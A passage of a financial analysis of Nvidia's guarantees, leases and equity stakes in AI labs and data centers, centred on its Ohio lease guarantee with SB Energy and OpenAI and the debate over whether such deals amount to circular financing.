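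Suppose an AI cloud bought $4 billion of Vera Rubin equipment for a new 100-megawatt data center, in line with Kress's $40 billion per gigawatt. The data center would bring in $1.5 billion a year when full, and Nvidia would guarantee $600 million of that. If the data center had no outside customers, Nvidia would owe $600 million a year. If it were full, Nvidia would owe nothing and, with a 10 percent share of revenue above the guaranteed minimum, would collect $90 million a year. Nvidia has not published the actual percentages, which probably vary by agreement.

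Kress told investors that in this model "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent. In the example, the sale would bring in about $3 billion of gross profit at Nvidia's recent margin of about 75 percent, while the revenue share would bring in $90 million a year. If the building were empty for a year, it would cost Nvidia more than six years of that share. Kress expected the model to produce billions of dollars of revenue over the medium to long term. That is plausible across many data centers, but selling chips is still the main reason for Nvidia to use the model.

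Kress also said that "independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits" and that Nvidia was not making loans. The banks do lend the money, but Nvidia's minimum is one of the merits they consider. Kress herself said that it gave lenders the confidence to go ahead, and Fortune wrote that the commitment "satisfies the banks".

The deal also favours the clouds on price, because they can stop supplying Nvidia whenever another customer offers more. Nvidia therefore tends to be left with capacity when rents are low and demand is weak. In effect, the clouds hold a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price if the market falls. Nvidia's own chip sales would probably be falling at the same time. Unlike an ordinary guarantor, though, Nvidia can use the computing for its own research.

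### Leases that Nvidia means to pass on

By 26 July, Nvidia had gone further and leased data centers itself, signing $20 billion of leases that it expected to reassign to third parties. The leases last about fifteen years and should begin between early 2027 and early 2029, depending on when construction finishes.

The developer gets a tenant with excellent credit and can borrow against the lease immediately. Nvidia gets control of a site while it decides which customer should have it, which is valuable when sites with power are scarce. If all goes well, a customer takes over the lease around the time the building opens and fills it with Nvidia equipment. Nvidia has not named the sites or the intended customers, and it has not published any third party's commitment to take the sites.

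If no customer appears, Nvidia owes the rent even though no one has defaulted, which makes this commitment riskier, dollar for dollar, than a guarantee. About $17 billion of the $20 billion falls due after January 2031, when today's shortage of data centers may be over. Transferring a lease may not end the risk either, because under ordinary property law the original tenant often remains liable if the new one stops paying, unless the landlord agrees to release it. If Nvidia remained liable, its lease would become much like a guarantee.

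### Buying shares in the AI labs

When Nvidia buys shares, it pays upfront and can lose no more than it paid. Kress said in August that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI labs. That total included its $30 billion stake in OpenAI.

Money that Nvidia invests can return to it through several companies. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing on Nvidia systems from Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft buys those systems from Nvidia and earns the money back from Anthropic. Anthropic's commitment was twice the maximum combined investment, so at least half of the $30 billion would have to come from customers or other investors.

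Kress called the investment in the labs a small fraction of the free cash flow that Nvidia expected over the same period, but she gave no dates for the period. Nvidia's cash flow statement shows that it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to 26 July, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. That was 57% of the $74.4 billion its operations brought in, though some of the purchases had nothing to do with AI labs.

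Gains on equity investments contributed $23.7 billion in those six months, about a sixth of Nvidia's profit before tax. Much of the gain was unrealized, and the value of an AI lab depends on many of the same expectations that support orders for chips. Nvidia had also promised to invest another $25 billion in the equity of AI labs, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, $18 billion of which could fall due before the end of January 2027.

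### Bringing in outside money

The six partners in Nvidia's $500 billion financing platforms are Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. They manage or raise money for pension funds, insurers and other large investors. The platforms would let AI labs use computing equipment without paying for it all in advance.

Huang told analysts in August that a gigawatt of data center capacity now costs about $60 billion. At that price, $500 billion would pay for a little over 8 gigawatts, or roughly the whole Ohio campus with its chips. But the $500 billion is a target, and the platforms had only just been announced.

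Outside investors would normally bear the loss if a lab stopped paying for equipment that they owned or had lent against. Kress argued that an owner could redeploy Nvidia's computers because they can serve any model and any customer. Investors may doubt that they could find a new user for a five-year-old system at a good price, and could ask Nvidia to absorb the first losses or guarantee a resale value. Kress did not say on the call whether Nvidia had agreed to either. If it did, Nvidia would take back part of the risk that the platforms were meant to move elsewhere, in the form of another guarantee.

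Nvidia held $3.3 billion of investments in infrastructure financiers at the end of July, before the six partnerships were announced. It could lose up to $4.7 billion on some of these investments, including money it had promised but not yet paid.

### What AMD, Broadcom and Google have offered

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of graphics processors from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in that market. The installations are to span several chip generations, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each.

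OpenAI receives the shares in stages. The first portion becomes available when the first gigawatt is installed, and later portions depend on further purchases and on AMD's share price, which has to reach $600 for the last of them. At $600 the full package would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. AMD's existing shareholders would bear that cost because their stake in the company would shrink, but their own shares would also have risen.

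The warrants resemble a discount that grows with the size of the order. OpenAI could sell the shares or borrow against them to pay for chips, but AMD has not promised lenders anything. In February 2026 AMD offered similar warrants to Meta, which has an investment-grade rating and can borrow cheaply. A buyer's weak credit rating therefore cannot be the only reason chipmakers offer such terms. AMD was also trying to win large customers from a dominant competitor.

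AMD, Broadcom and Google have also given guarantees to support data center developers or AI clouds. AMD reportedly backed a $300 million loan from Goldman Sachs in early 2026 that allowed Crusoe, a data center company, to buy AMD chips. If Crusoe could not find customers for the chips, AMD was to rent them itself. The arrangement combines a loan guarantee with a promise like the one Nvidia made to CoreWeave, on a much smaller scale.

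Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, so it competes with Nvidia as well as buying from it. In August 2025 Google guaranteed up to $3.2 billion of what Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, owed under ten-year leases with TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company that was converting a site in New York State into data centers. TeraWulf gave Google warrants that could bring Google's ownership of the company to about 14 percent.

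Google's guarantee looks the most like the Ohio deal. In both, a large technology company uses its credit to back a less established tenant so that the landlord can borrow and build, and the guarantor ends up with an interest in the landlord. In the Nscale deal, Nvidia took its warrants from the tenant instead. A tenant's shares would probably be worth very little by the time a guarantor had to pay. A landlord may survive losing a tenant, especially if a guarantor covers the rent, so Google's warrants should hold their value somewhat better in a default.

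### How Ohio compares

| Arrangement | Form | Amount | What the financier receives | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Nscale | Lease guarantee | Up to $860.3 million | Warrants in Nscale | Nvidia, after using the escrow |
| Nvidia and AI clouds | Take-or-pay with revenue sharing | $36 billion | Chip sales and part of the rental revenue | Nvidia up to its commitment, then the clouds and their lenders |
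| Nvidia's leases for third parties | Direct lease | $20 billion | Control of sites for its customers | Nvidia, until another tenant takes over |
| Nvidia and frontier AI labs | Equity | Nearly $50 billion | Shares | Nvidia, alongside other shareholders |
| Nvidia's financing platforms | Third-party capital | Over $500 billion (target) | Chip sales | Outside investors, unless Nvidia adds guarantees |
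| AMD and OpenAI | Warrants given to the buyer | Up to 160 million AMD shares | Orders for up to 6 gigawatts | AMD's shareholders, through dilution |
| AMD and Crusoe | Loan guarantee | $300 million | Chip sales | AMD |
| Google and TeraWulf | Lease guarantee | Up to $3.2 billion | Warrants in TeraWulf | Google up to its cap, then TeraWulf and its lenders |
| Nvidia and SB Energy (Ohio) | Residual value guarantee and equity | Up to $105 billion, plus $1.5 billion | Exclusive supply and a stake in SB Energy | Nvidia up to its cap, then SB Energy and its lenders |

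When Nvidia signed the Ohio deal, the deal's cap was 30 times the total of Nvidia's guarantees for AI clouds. The whole amount depended on one tenant, whereas Nvidia could expect some AI clouds to keep paying if others failed.

The guarantee is also unusually long. Nvidia's guarantees for AI clouds last five to seven years, not much longer than customers tend to keep a generation of AI chips in heavy use. In Ohio, Nvidia has backed 20-year leases, so it could still be exposed long after OpenAI has replaced the first chips it buys for the site.

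The length of the leases explains part of the difference in size. Google's $3.2 billion covered about 360 megawatts, or roughly $9 billion per gigawatt, compared with $24.7 billion per gigawatt in Ohio. Per year of the lease, the figures are closer, at about $0.9 billion per gigawatt for Google and $1.2 billion for Nvidia. Nvidia's guarantee also includes power and transmission costs, which could account for much of the remaining difference.

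Nvidia has less cash protection in the Ohio deal than it had with Nscale, whose escrow covered more than half of the guarantee. Nvidia has disclosed no escrow on that scale for Ohio and depends mainly on OpenAI for repayment. It is also paying for its shares in SB Energy, whereas Nscale and TeraWulf gave their guarantors warrants.

In the Ohio deal, Nvidia instead got exclusive supply. Its August report mentions exclusivity for the Ohio guarantee but not for any of the AI cloud guarantees. As far as the published terms show, an AI cloud that buys Nvidia equipment under a revenue-sharing agreement can choose another supplier for its next purchase. The Ohio terms give Nvidia a claim on future orders, whereas its other customers have not yet decided on theirs.

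## The case that the deal is circular financing

Critics of the Ohio deal object mainly to Nvidia providing its credit in exchange for exclusive supply. In July Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American housing before the 2008 crisis, summed up the objection as "around and around we go", Constantin reported. Burry was commenting on talks over a $250 billion guarantee, three weeks before the companies signed a smaller one. He was also short Nvidia, so he stood to profit if its shares fell.

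After the signing, Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, asked whether the investment or the revenue had come first. Hong took the smaller guarantee as a sign of worry that Nvidia was creating artificial demand for its chips. That inference is weak, since most of the reduction came from covering fewer gigawatts. Hong also attributed the worry to AI investors in general without quoting any. Axios expected the deal to revive fears of a "circular" bubble that could endanger the wider financial system. Omdia analyst Alan Howard had a narrower concern, that Nvidia had taken on too much risk.

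Economists and central bankers made the more detailed criticisms in the autumn, mostly about the AI industry as a whole.

### Three complaints under one name

People who call a deal circular may mean that the supplier's money comes back to it as sales, that the supplier's credit allows purchases that lenders would otherwise refuse to fund, or that the companies' values have come to depend on one another. One of these complaints can apply to a deal without the others.

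Share purchases are the clearest example of how a supplier's money can return to it as sales. Suppose Nvidia paid $10 billion for new shares in an AI lab, which spent all of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would report $10 billion of revenue and, at its recent margin, about $7.5 billion of gross profit. It would not record the share purchase as an expense, because the shares are an asset. But it would have about $2.5 billion less cash, since it would have got its $10 billion back but spent a quarter of that amount making the chips. Whether Nvidia gained overall would depend on the eventual value of the shares.

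When a supplier lends its credit, as Nvidia did in Ohio, it may never pay out any cash. The danger is that orders stop showing what customers would buy without help. The European Central Bank (ECB) warned in November, in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". Chip factories, power companies and lenders that plan around Nvidia's sales could then build or finance too much. However, the ECB said only that demand is hard to measure, so the demand may still exist.

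The complaint about values applies even if customers would have placed every order anyway. The companies could still lose value together because they hold one another's shares and commitments. When investors value OpenAI more highly, its shareholders report gains, which makes it easier for them to put more money into AI. If investors value OpenAI less, its shareholders can report losses and find it harder to keep investing.

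*Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), written for the central-bank-owned Bank for International Settlements, measured how common such ties are. It counted an investment by one AI firm in another as circular if the two also had a supplier-customer relationship at any point between 2021 and 2025. Among 1,246 AI firms, it found 972 investment relationships. Circular deals made up 16.1 percent of deals between AI firms by number but 46.4 percent by value, so they were much larger on average than the others. In 64 percent of cases the investor was also the supplier, as Nvidia is to OpenAI.

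The share by value overstates how much of the money came from trading partners. Frost and colleagues counted an entire funding round as circular if any AI investor in it also did business with the company raising the money. By that rule, Nvidia's $30 billion would make all $122 billion of OpenAI's 2026 round circular. But their data cover only equity and debt deals, so the same method would probably miss Nvidia's largest commitment in Ohio, which is a guarantee.

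### The links in Ohio, one by one

The Ohio deal contains at least six financial links between the companies, and they support different complaints.

| Link | Money returns to Nvidia as sales | Nvidia's credit enables purchases | Values depend on one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's $30 billion of OpenAI shares | Partly | No | Yes |
| Nvidia's $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy | Hardly | Slightly | Yes |
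| Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusive supply | Only through new orders | Yes | Slightly |
| OpenAI's stake in SB Energy | No | No | Yes |
| SoftBank's ownership of SB Energy and its OpenAI shares | No | No | Yes |

Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI shares is the best evidence that its money comes back as sales. OpenAI has named Nvidia's capital as one source of its rent, and the published terms do not bar it from spending the same capital on chips. By Nvidia's cost estimate, however, the full $30 billion would pay for only 15 to 20 percent of the first generation of equipment, and OpenAI has many other bills to pay from the same funds.

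Nvidia's $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy can do little to raise chip sales directly, because SB Energy builds data centers and power plants while its tenant supplies the computers. But the investment gives Nvidia a stake in a company whose largest planned campus depends on rent from OpenAI.

The guarantee creates no loop of cash, because Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults, and the money then goes to SB Energy. Huang has told critics that OpenAI will pay the lease. His reply therefore addresses the complaint that Nvidia's money returns to it, but not the complaint that OpenAI relies on Nvidia's credit. The guarantee is the strongest evidence of that reliance, since OpenAI has no investment-grade rating and the landlord made the lease conditional on Nvidia's signature.

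Exclusivity links this credit to Nvidia's sales, because nearly all the orders that the guarantee makes possible must go to Nvidia. Without it, OpenAI could use AMD's processors or chips of its own design to fill the campus that Nvidia is helping to build. Critics therefore have a good argument for calling the deal circular, even though the money for the chips may come from somebody else. Their argument for treating the orders as certain is weaker, because the published terms set no minimum purchase.

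OpenAI has also invested in SB Energy, its landlord. It will pay rent to SB Energy, which will pay OpenAI for software. In the scheme that Frost and colleagues use, this is a customer financing its supplier while the two sell to each other. None of this money has to pass through Nvidia. The arrangement links the values of the two companies, because a lease with OpenAI makes SB Energy's shares more valuable and OpenAI owns some of them. If SB Energy lists on the stock market, outside investors will have to value a company whose main tenant is a shareholder and whose main lease relies on another shareholder's guarantee.

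SoftBank's position is closer to a round trip than Nvidia's. SoftBank invests in OpenAI, OpenAI has said it will use investors' capital to pay rent, and the rent goes to SoftBank's subsidiary. Even if the money pays for a data center that OpenAI badly needs, both of SoftBank's investments would still depend on OpenAI.

Nvidia has a more severe version of the same problem, because it owns shares in both the tenant, OpenAI, and the landlord, SB Energy, guarantees the lease and expects to sell the computers. If OpenAI ran short of money, Nvidia could lose on all four at once. Bankers use the term wrong-way risk for an exposure that grows as the other party becomes less able to pay.

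A large source of outside money would weaken all three complaints. According to earlier reports, Japan is funding the campus's power under its trade deal with the United States. But *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted on 30 November that SB Energy has said it has no agreement, binding or non-binding, with any government on funding the plants.

### The Federal Reserve's November report

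Nvidia's Ohio deal is close to the circular financing that the Federal Reserve described in its *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November. The report has a section called "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout", which none of the previous five editions had, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. According to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the report, the Fed described how makers of graphics processors often guarantee the resale value of chips used as collateral, so that AI companies can borrow to buy them. Chip designers and large cloud companies often also buy shares in those borrowers, and the Fed wrote that the combination creates a circular dynamic. In Ohio, Nvidia also combined a guarantee with equity, but it guaranteed leases on buildings, not the resale value of chips.

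The Fed counted more than $1 trillion of leases that Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had signed but that had not yet begun. It also counted at least another $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Fed Governor Michael Barr said in Milan three days later that the maximum was above $3 trillion and that he expected the seven companies' recorded debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

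Those two figures are not directly comparable, as the Fed cautioned. The $3 trillion figure is undiscounted, so a lease at $1 billion a year for 20 years counts as $20 billion, although at an interest rate of 6 percent it would be worth about $11.5 billion today. The $3 trillion figure also includes guarantees at their maximum, whether or not anyone expects to pay them.

Little of the $3 trillion is circular financing. Cape Fear Advisors recalculated the total from the companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. About $1.14 trillion was leases that had not yet started, and $1.93 trillion was contracts for supplies and other purchases, such as Alphabet's $707 billion for equipment, energy and content. Guarantees and similar support for other companies came to $115 billion, about 4 percent of the total. Alphabet accounted for $51.4 billion of that support, Broadcom for $29 billion, Meta for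 $28 billion and Nvidia for $3.5 billion.

These figures leave out the Ohio deal, which Nvidia signed seven weeks after the date of the Fed's chart. Adding it brings the guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7 percent of the total. Critics who cite the $3 trillion as a measure of circular financing therefore exaggerate greatly. The Ohio deal is still unusual, because with one contract Nvidia almost doubled the support that all seven companies had given to others. The Fed did not state whether its total included the guarantee.

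The Fed warned that these connections could pass losses on to the largest technology companies if the boom turned, and that those companies could have far more at risk than the debts on their balance sheets show. Developers borrow against the big companies' leases, and Lichtenberg reported that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of that debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to a broad group that includes technology companies, data center developers, private lenders and utilities.

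Barr was most concerned about how difficult these exposures are to trace. He warned that opacity can make a selloff worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". A change in regulation may make the exposures even harder to trace. Hong reported that Securities and Exchange Commission staff concluded in July that some data center debt falls outside the rules that make sponsors of securitized loans keep part of the risk. A sponsor can then sell all of the debt to other investors, and so has less reason to check it carefully.

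By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing that year, about five times the total for all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31 percent of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. The Fed put outstanding public debt of this kind at more than $1.1 trillion and noted that private loans make the total harder to measure.

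The report also includes a survey of market contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms. In September and October, 87 percent of 23 contacts, or 20 people, named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from half of 20 contacts in the spring. The next most common answer in the autumn was a broad fall in the prices of risky assets, at 52 percent.

The survey in the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* gives critics some support, but its questions did not cover circular financing. In the spring, contacts who mentioned AI were worried about share prices, debt-funded spending and jobs. By the autumn, their worries reportedly included AI-driven cyberattacks and complex forms of AI financing, though some of the 20 contacts may have been thinking only of cyberattacks.

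### What happened to Lucent and Nortel

Critics most often cite the telecom boom of the late 1990s as a precedent. Lucent, an American company, and Nortel, a Canadian one, were then North America's largest makers of telephone and network equipment. After Congress opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, dozens of new carriers set out to build networks. Many had few customers and little cash, so the equipment makers lent them money or guaranteed their loans.

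By the end of 2000, Lucent had committed about $8 billion to customers in this way and Nortel about $3 billion. Customers had not yet borrowed all of that money. The best-known borrower was Winstar, a wireless carrier to which Lucent had agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion. Lucent could record a sale when it delivered the equipment, but repayment would take years and depended on Winstar finding enough subscribers.

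Investors stopped funding the new carriers in 2000 and 2001. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, and many others failed around the same time. Lucent set aside more than $2 billion that fiscal year for bad debts and customer financing, and rating agencies cut its own debt below investment grade.

The unpaid loans were only a small part of the damage. Lucent's net loss for fiscal 2001 was about $16 billion, and its revenue fell by more than half between fiscal 2000 and fiscal 2002. Nortel lost about $27 billion in 2001, mostly because it wrote down the value of companies it had bought during the boom. Both had expanded to serve demand that disappeared when easy financing ended. Lucent merged with its French rival Alcatel in 2006, and Nortel went bankrupt in 2009.

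### How well the comparison fits Nvidia

Nvidia's guarantees for customers, $118 billion as of November, equal about a quarter of a year's revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. Lucent's $8 billion in support for its customers was roughly the same share of its annual revenue. Both suppliers backed customers that many lenders considered too risky, and a default would be likely to come just as orders were falling.

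Lucent had committed far more relative to its profit than Nvidia has. Lucent earned a little over $1 billion in fiscal 2000, so its commitments equaled more than six years' profit. Nvidia earned $59.7 billion in the three months to 26 July, and two such quarters would cover every guarantee it has given. Lucent was also short of cash when its customers failed. Chipmakers have so far paid for their expansion from their own earnings, while the companies that build data centers rely increasingly on debt, according to a St. Louis Fed paper on ten large technology companies, summarized in EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026).

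Lucent lent carriers money to buy its equipment, and when a carrier failed, Lucent was left with a claim on used gear that other bankrupt carriers were also selling. Nvidia has guaranteed leases on buildings with a power supply, and SB Energy may be able to lease those buildings to another tenant. Nvidia also owes nothing in Ohio until the first phase opens in 2028, whereas Lucent's customers had already drawn much of their financing when the boom ended.

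The Ohio deal looks riskier than Lucent's loans in two ways. It depends on a single tenant, while Lucent lent to many carriers, though this helped less than it might have because so many of them failed together. The guarantee also runs far longer than an equipment loan.

Most of Nvidia's sales go to large cloud companies that need no guarantee, but Lucent also sold mainly to big, established carriers, and they cut their spending when the telecom boom ended. The size of the current boom makes a similar cut more worrying. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, projected that AI investment would average about 3.6 percent of US economic output a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railroad, electrification or telecom booms reached.

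The large cloud companies' cash flow had been one of the clearest differences from the telecom boom, and the Fed acknowledged that it had reduced their need to borrow, at least until this year. Van Nieuwerburgh expects capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to exceed $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020, and to surpass their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Nvidia's best customers are therefore also becoming more dependent on lenders. If Nvidia's data center sales fell by about a third for one year, the lost gross profit at its present margin would equal the entire Ohio guarantee.

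## Nvidia's case that the deal is not circular

In the essay it published with the deal, Nvidia asked whether the Ohio arrangement was circular financing and answered, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." Nvidia supports that answer by explaining why AI labs need help, why sites are worth securing early and how little it expects to lose. Huang and Kress made parts of this argument on the August earnings call, and Kress returned to it in November as interim chief executive.

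### Why Nvidia lends its credit to AI labs

Nvidia's case starts with the fact that the labs' sales are growing fast but their credit is weak. Kress told analysts on Nvidia's August call that a shortage of computing power, not their technology or customer demand, limits the labs' growth. If so, a lab with more computers would serve more users, earn more and become a better credit risk, and Nvidia would only be supporting it for the few years until its credit improved. The clause that ends the guarantee once OpenAI has a satisfactory credit rating fits that account well.

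Economists usually give two reasons why a seller might safely extend credit where a bank would not. The seller may know the customer's business better, and it may be able to resell the goods more easily if the customer fails. Nvidia claims both advantages. It sees orders from the whole industry, and it argues that many other customers could use its computers. But Nvidia also profits from the sale, so it could accept a risk that a bank would be right to refuse.

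Kress also said that customers' forecasts implied Nvidia's sales would double in fiscal 2028, while its suppliers could support growth of only about 70 percent. A company that can't fill its orders has little reason to create artificial demand. This argument is strong for 2027 but weaker for the Ohio site, because Kress expected the shortage to last at least until the fiscal year ends in January 2028, and the first Ohio building opens after that.

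In its argument, Nvidia concedes that OpenAI is relying on Nvidia's credit but disputes the critics' inference that the orders are therefore artificial. Whether they are depends on how much computing OpenAI's own customers want.

Kress expected labs that rely on Nvidia's balance sheet to account for roughly a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, calculated that 70 percent growth would bring that year's revenue to between $690 billion and $700 billion, so a quarter would be about $175 billion. In November, Kress said the leading labs made up about 15 percent of data center revenue for the current year. If she counted labs the same way both times, Nvidia's sales to them are growing much faster than the rest of its business.

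Kress meant the August figure as reassurance, because the other three-quarters would go to customers with an investment-grade rating or the backing of a company that has one. She did not say whether Nvidia counts as such a backer. If it does, those three-quarters could include AI clouds whose income Nvidia has guaranteed.

### Securing land and power like memory

Huang told analysts that customers can no longer just buy the technology and switch it on, because land, power and a building often have to be secured two or three years ahead. Nvidia therefore works with power companies and site developers long before it ships a computer. He compared this with Nvidia's early agreements with memory suppliers. He said people used to ask why a chip company was bothering with those agreements, and now understood that it was "really quite genius".

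Nvidia made the same comparison in its essay, describing the Ohio guarantee as ordinary supply-chain management, in which it commits to a scarce input once it can see the demand. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, gave the memory half of the comparison some outside support, telling Gerut that Nvidia had probably got ahead of rising memory prices by signing long-term agreements early. But the agreements did not fully protect Nvidia. On the same call, Kress lowered her forecast for profit margins because memory had become even more expensive than she expected.

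Nvidia makes larger commitments of this kind than those in Ohio. Its supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to July, and the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that they had reached $390 billion by the November results. But Kress said the largest parts fall within the first three years, whereas the last Ohio guarantee could run until 2050.

The comparison to reserving memory fits the exclusive chip supply best. When Nvidia reserves memory, its competitors can't have it, and the exclusivity clause similarly keeps competitors' chips out of the Ohio buildings.

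The comparison with memory fits the guarantee less well. Nvidia puts memory into products it can sell to anyone, whereas the Ohio buildings are an input to OpenAI's business. Lenders want Nvidia's guarantee because they doubt that OpenAI can pay for the buildings over 20 years. The guarantee ends if OpenAI's credit rating becomes good enough, but that rating wouldn't matter if Nvidia only wanted to hold on to a scarce site. The $20 billion of leases that Nvidia has signed in its own name and intends to pass on to customers are much closer to reserving a supply of memory. The comparison therefore gives Nvidia a sensible business reason for the Ohio deal, but it doesn't address the complaint about borrowed credit.

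### "OpenAI will pay the lease"

Nvidia's reply is a good answer to the claim that it is paying for the buildings and getting its money back through chip sales, because Nvidia pays nothing unless OpenAI defaults. The reply does not cover the $30 billion Nvidia paid for OpenAI's shares.

It also doesn't answer the complaint that OpenAI is relying on Nvidia's credit. Suppose a landlord refuses a young tenant until her father co-signs the lease. Even if she pays the rent for years and he never spends a cent, she got the apartment because of his signature. If he also owned a furniture shop, and the lease allowed only furniture from that shop, the arrangement would look a lot like the one in Ohio. The tenant might well have bought his furniture anyway, but her record of paying rent can't settle that part of the dispute.

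Prompt payment would not separate the companies' fortunes either, because Nvidia would still own shares in both OpenAI and SB Energy.

### How much Nvidia thinks it could lose

Nvidia stresses that its support is partial and shrinks as OpenAI pays. These limits make the deal very different from giving OpenAI $105 billion in cash. But the credit support is still just as useful to OpenAI, because lenders value the promise whether or not they ever call on it. The wrong-way risk from linked values also remains.

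Kress went further in November, telling analysts that Nvidia's guarantees would no longer exist if construction ran into difficulty, according to Yicai. She wrote in her commentary that commitments to AI clouds and labs take effect only once the customer has financed its equipment and the computers are installed, running and accepted. Where that condition applies, Nvidia has sold its first chips before it takes any risk on the building. This protects Nvidia but ties its credit even more closely to its sales.

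The Ohio template is less absolute on both points. Its legible text does not require working computers, and it provides for a payment in some cases when the lease ends before a phase is ready. Kress may have been thinking mainly of the AI clouds, or simplifying.

Nvidia calls the chance to fill one site with several generations of its computers "the essential economic point". Huang expects each generation to bring in more revenue per gigawatt than the one before. Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo asked whether the current $40 billion per gigawatt might become $60 billion or $80 billion, and Huang said only that it would be higher. At $60 billion per gigawatt, one refit of the first 4.25 gigawatts would cost $255 billion.

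If power is scarce and the equipment in each gigawatt keeps getting more expensive, the right to fill a site with its chips becomes more valuable to Nvidia every few years. This explains why Nvidia would take on a 20-year risk for what might look like a single sale. It is a weak defence against the charge of circularity, because it means that Nvidia has lent its credit in the hope of several rounds of orders, and that OpenAI would have to find a larger sum for each round.

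Finally, Nvidia argues that another cloud provider, business or lab could take OpenAI's place if it left, because Nvidia's computers run almost any AI model and use CUDA, the software platform that most AI developers already know. Kress made the same point in August, and in November she added that customers were renewing contracts for some older chips at up to twice the original price.

Nvidia's strongest answer to the complaint about linked values is that another tenant could replace OpenAI. If the campus would be worth nearly as much with a different tenant, SB Energy's prospects and Nvidia's guarantee depend much less on OpenAI. But Nvidia's evidence is mostly about computers, while the guarantee covers buildings and power in southern Ohio. The argument also holds only if another tenant has money when OpenAI has run out.

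### Kress's reply to the critics

Kress raised the charge in her prepared remarks on the August call. "We know some will call this circular financing," she said. "We see it differently." She argued that the frontier labs are "once-in-a-generation companies" at the start of a major change in computing, and said she expected them to become the largest technology companies in history. She thought the investments would do very well, judged by the strength of the labs' demand, the business they create for Nvidia, the ecosystem they build on its platform and the returns on its shares. She also called the risk limited.

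This is an argument that the investments are good, but they could still be circular, since a supplier can make a great deal of money by financing its customers and selling to them. Kress counted the business that the labs create for Nvidia among the returns on supporting them, which is how a company would describe successful vendor financing. She also counted the returns on Nvidia's shares in the labs, thereby accepting that Nvidia's results would depend partly on what the labs are worth.

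No analyst on the August call asked directly about circular financing. Vivek Arya of Bank of America came closest. He totalled Nvidia's disclosed commitments at about $500 billion, and asked whether more investments were coming and how much cash they would need in fiscal 2028. He also asked Huang why Nvidia was helping labs that design their own chips, and mentioned OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, which OpenAI had just compared favourably with Nvidia's Blackwell.

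Huang replied that chips like these mostly do one job in one company's cloud, while Nvidia's systems handle every stage of AI work and run anywhere. He was completely confident that the labs would stay customers for a long time, and his only regret was not having invested "more and sooner". Kress pointed out that the total included commitments to suppliers, which Nvidia needs to build its products. That was a fair correction, since these commitments account for more than half of Arya's $500 billion. Neither said how much more Nvidia would invest or how much cash it would need.

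If Huang is right that the labs will choose Nvidia's systems on merit, it is harder to see why Nvidia needed exclusivity in Ohio. Nvidia may not have wanted to depend on winning every order over 20 years, which is a long time in computing.

### Analysts and investors who agree

Few analysts have defended the Ohio deal specifically. The clearest support for Nvidia's wider position came from Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers* (Estrada, 2026). Ives thought the August results helped settle some of the concerns about technology shares related to financing and balance sheets. He believed customers were earning money from AI sooner than expected, but said the problem of debt was "not going away". His argument addresses whether the demand is real, but he did not discuss whether OpenAI could have leased the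 campus on its own credit.

Estrada saw the results as the strongest rebuttal yet to people who think AI is a bubble. She stressed that about half of Nvidia's data center sales now come from outside the largest cloud companies, so the company depends less on four or five buyers' budgets. But many of the customers that need Nvidia's help are in this other half. Kress said in November that the latest growth in sales to this group came mainly from deliveries to leading AI clouds and from labs starting to build their own data centers. A wider range of customers makes Nvidia safer if one large buyer cuts back, but it may also make more of Nvidia's sales depend on Nvidia's own support.

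Other investors were less convinced. In a note quoted by Gerut, Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial wrote that Nvidia's credit default swap (CDS) spread, the yearly price of insuring its debt, rose from 0.40 to 0.82 percent of the amount insured when the talks over a $250 billion guarantee became public in July. He added that Nvidia's shares lost about $250 billion in value, and that investors took the smaller final guarantee to mean "less demand and not less risk". If he is right, some investors had come to treat the size of Nvidia's support as a measure of its future sales, which is what critics of circular financing worry about.

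### Stricter terms after Huang

Kress has since narrowed the case for this kind of support. On the 17 November call, she said she was proud of what Nvidia had done for the industry so far, but that the company was rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments and guarantees as the market matured and other sources of capital appeared. According to 钛媒体's *英伟达临时CEO* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the call, customers without an investment-grade rating, including all private companies, would have to show firm demand from their own customers. Any financing would focus on land, power and buildings, so Nvidia has not ruled out more deals like the one in Ohio.

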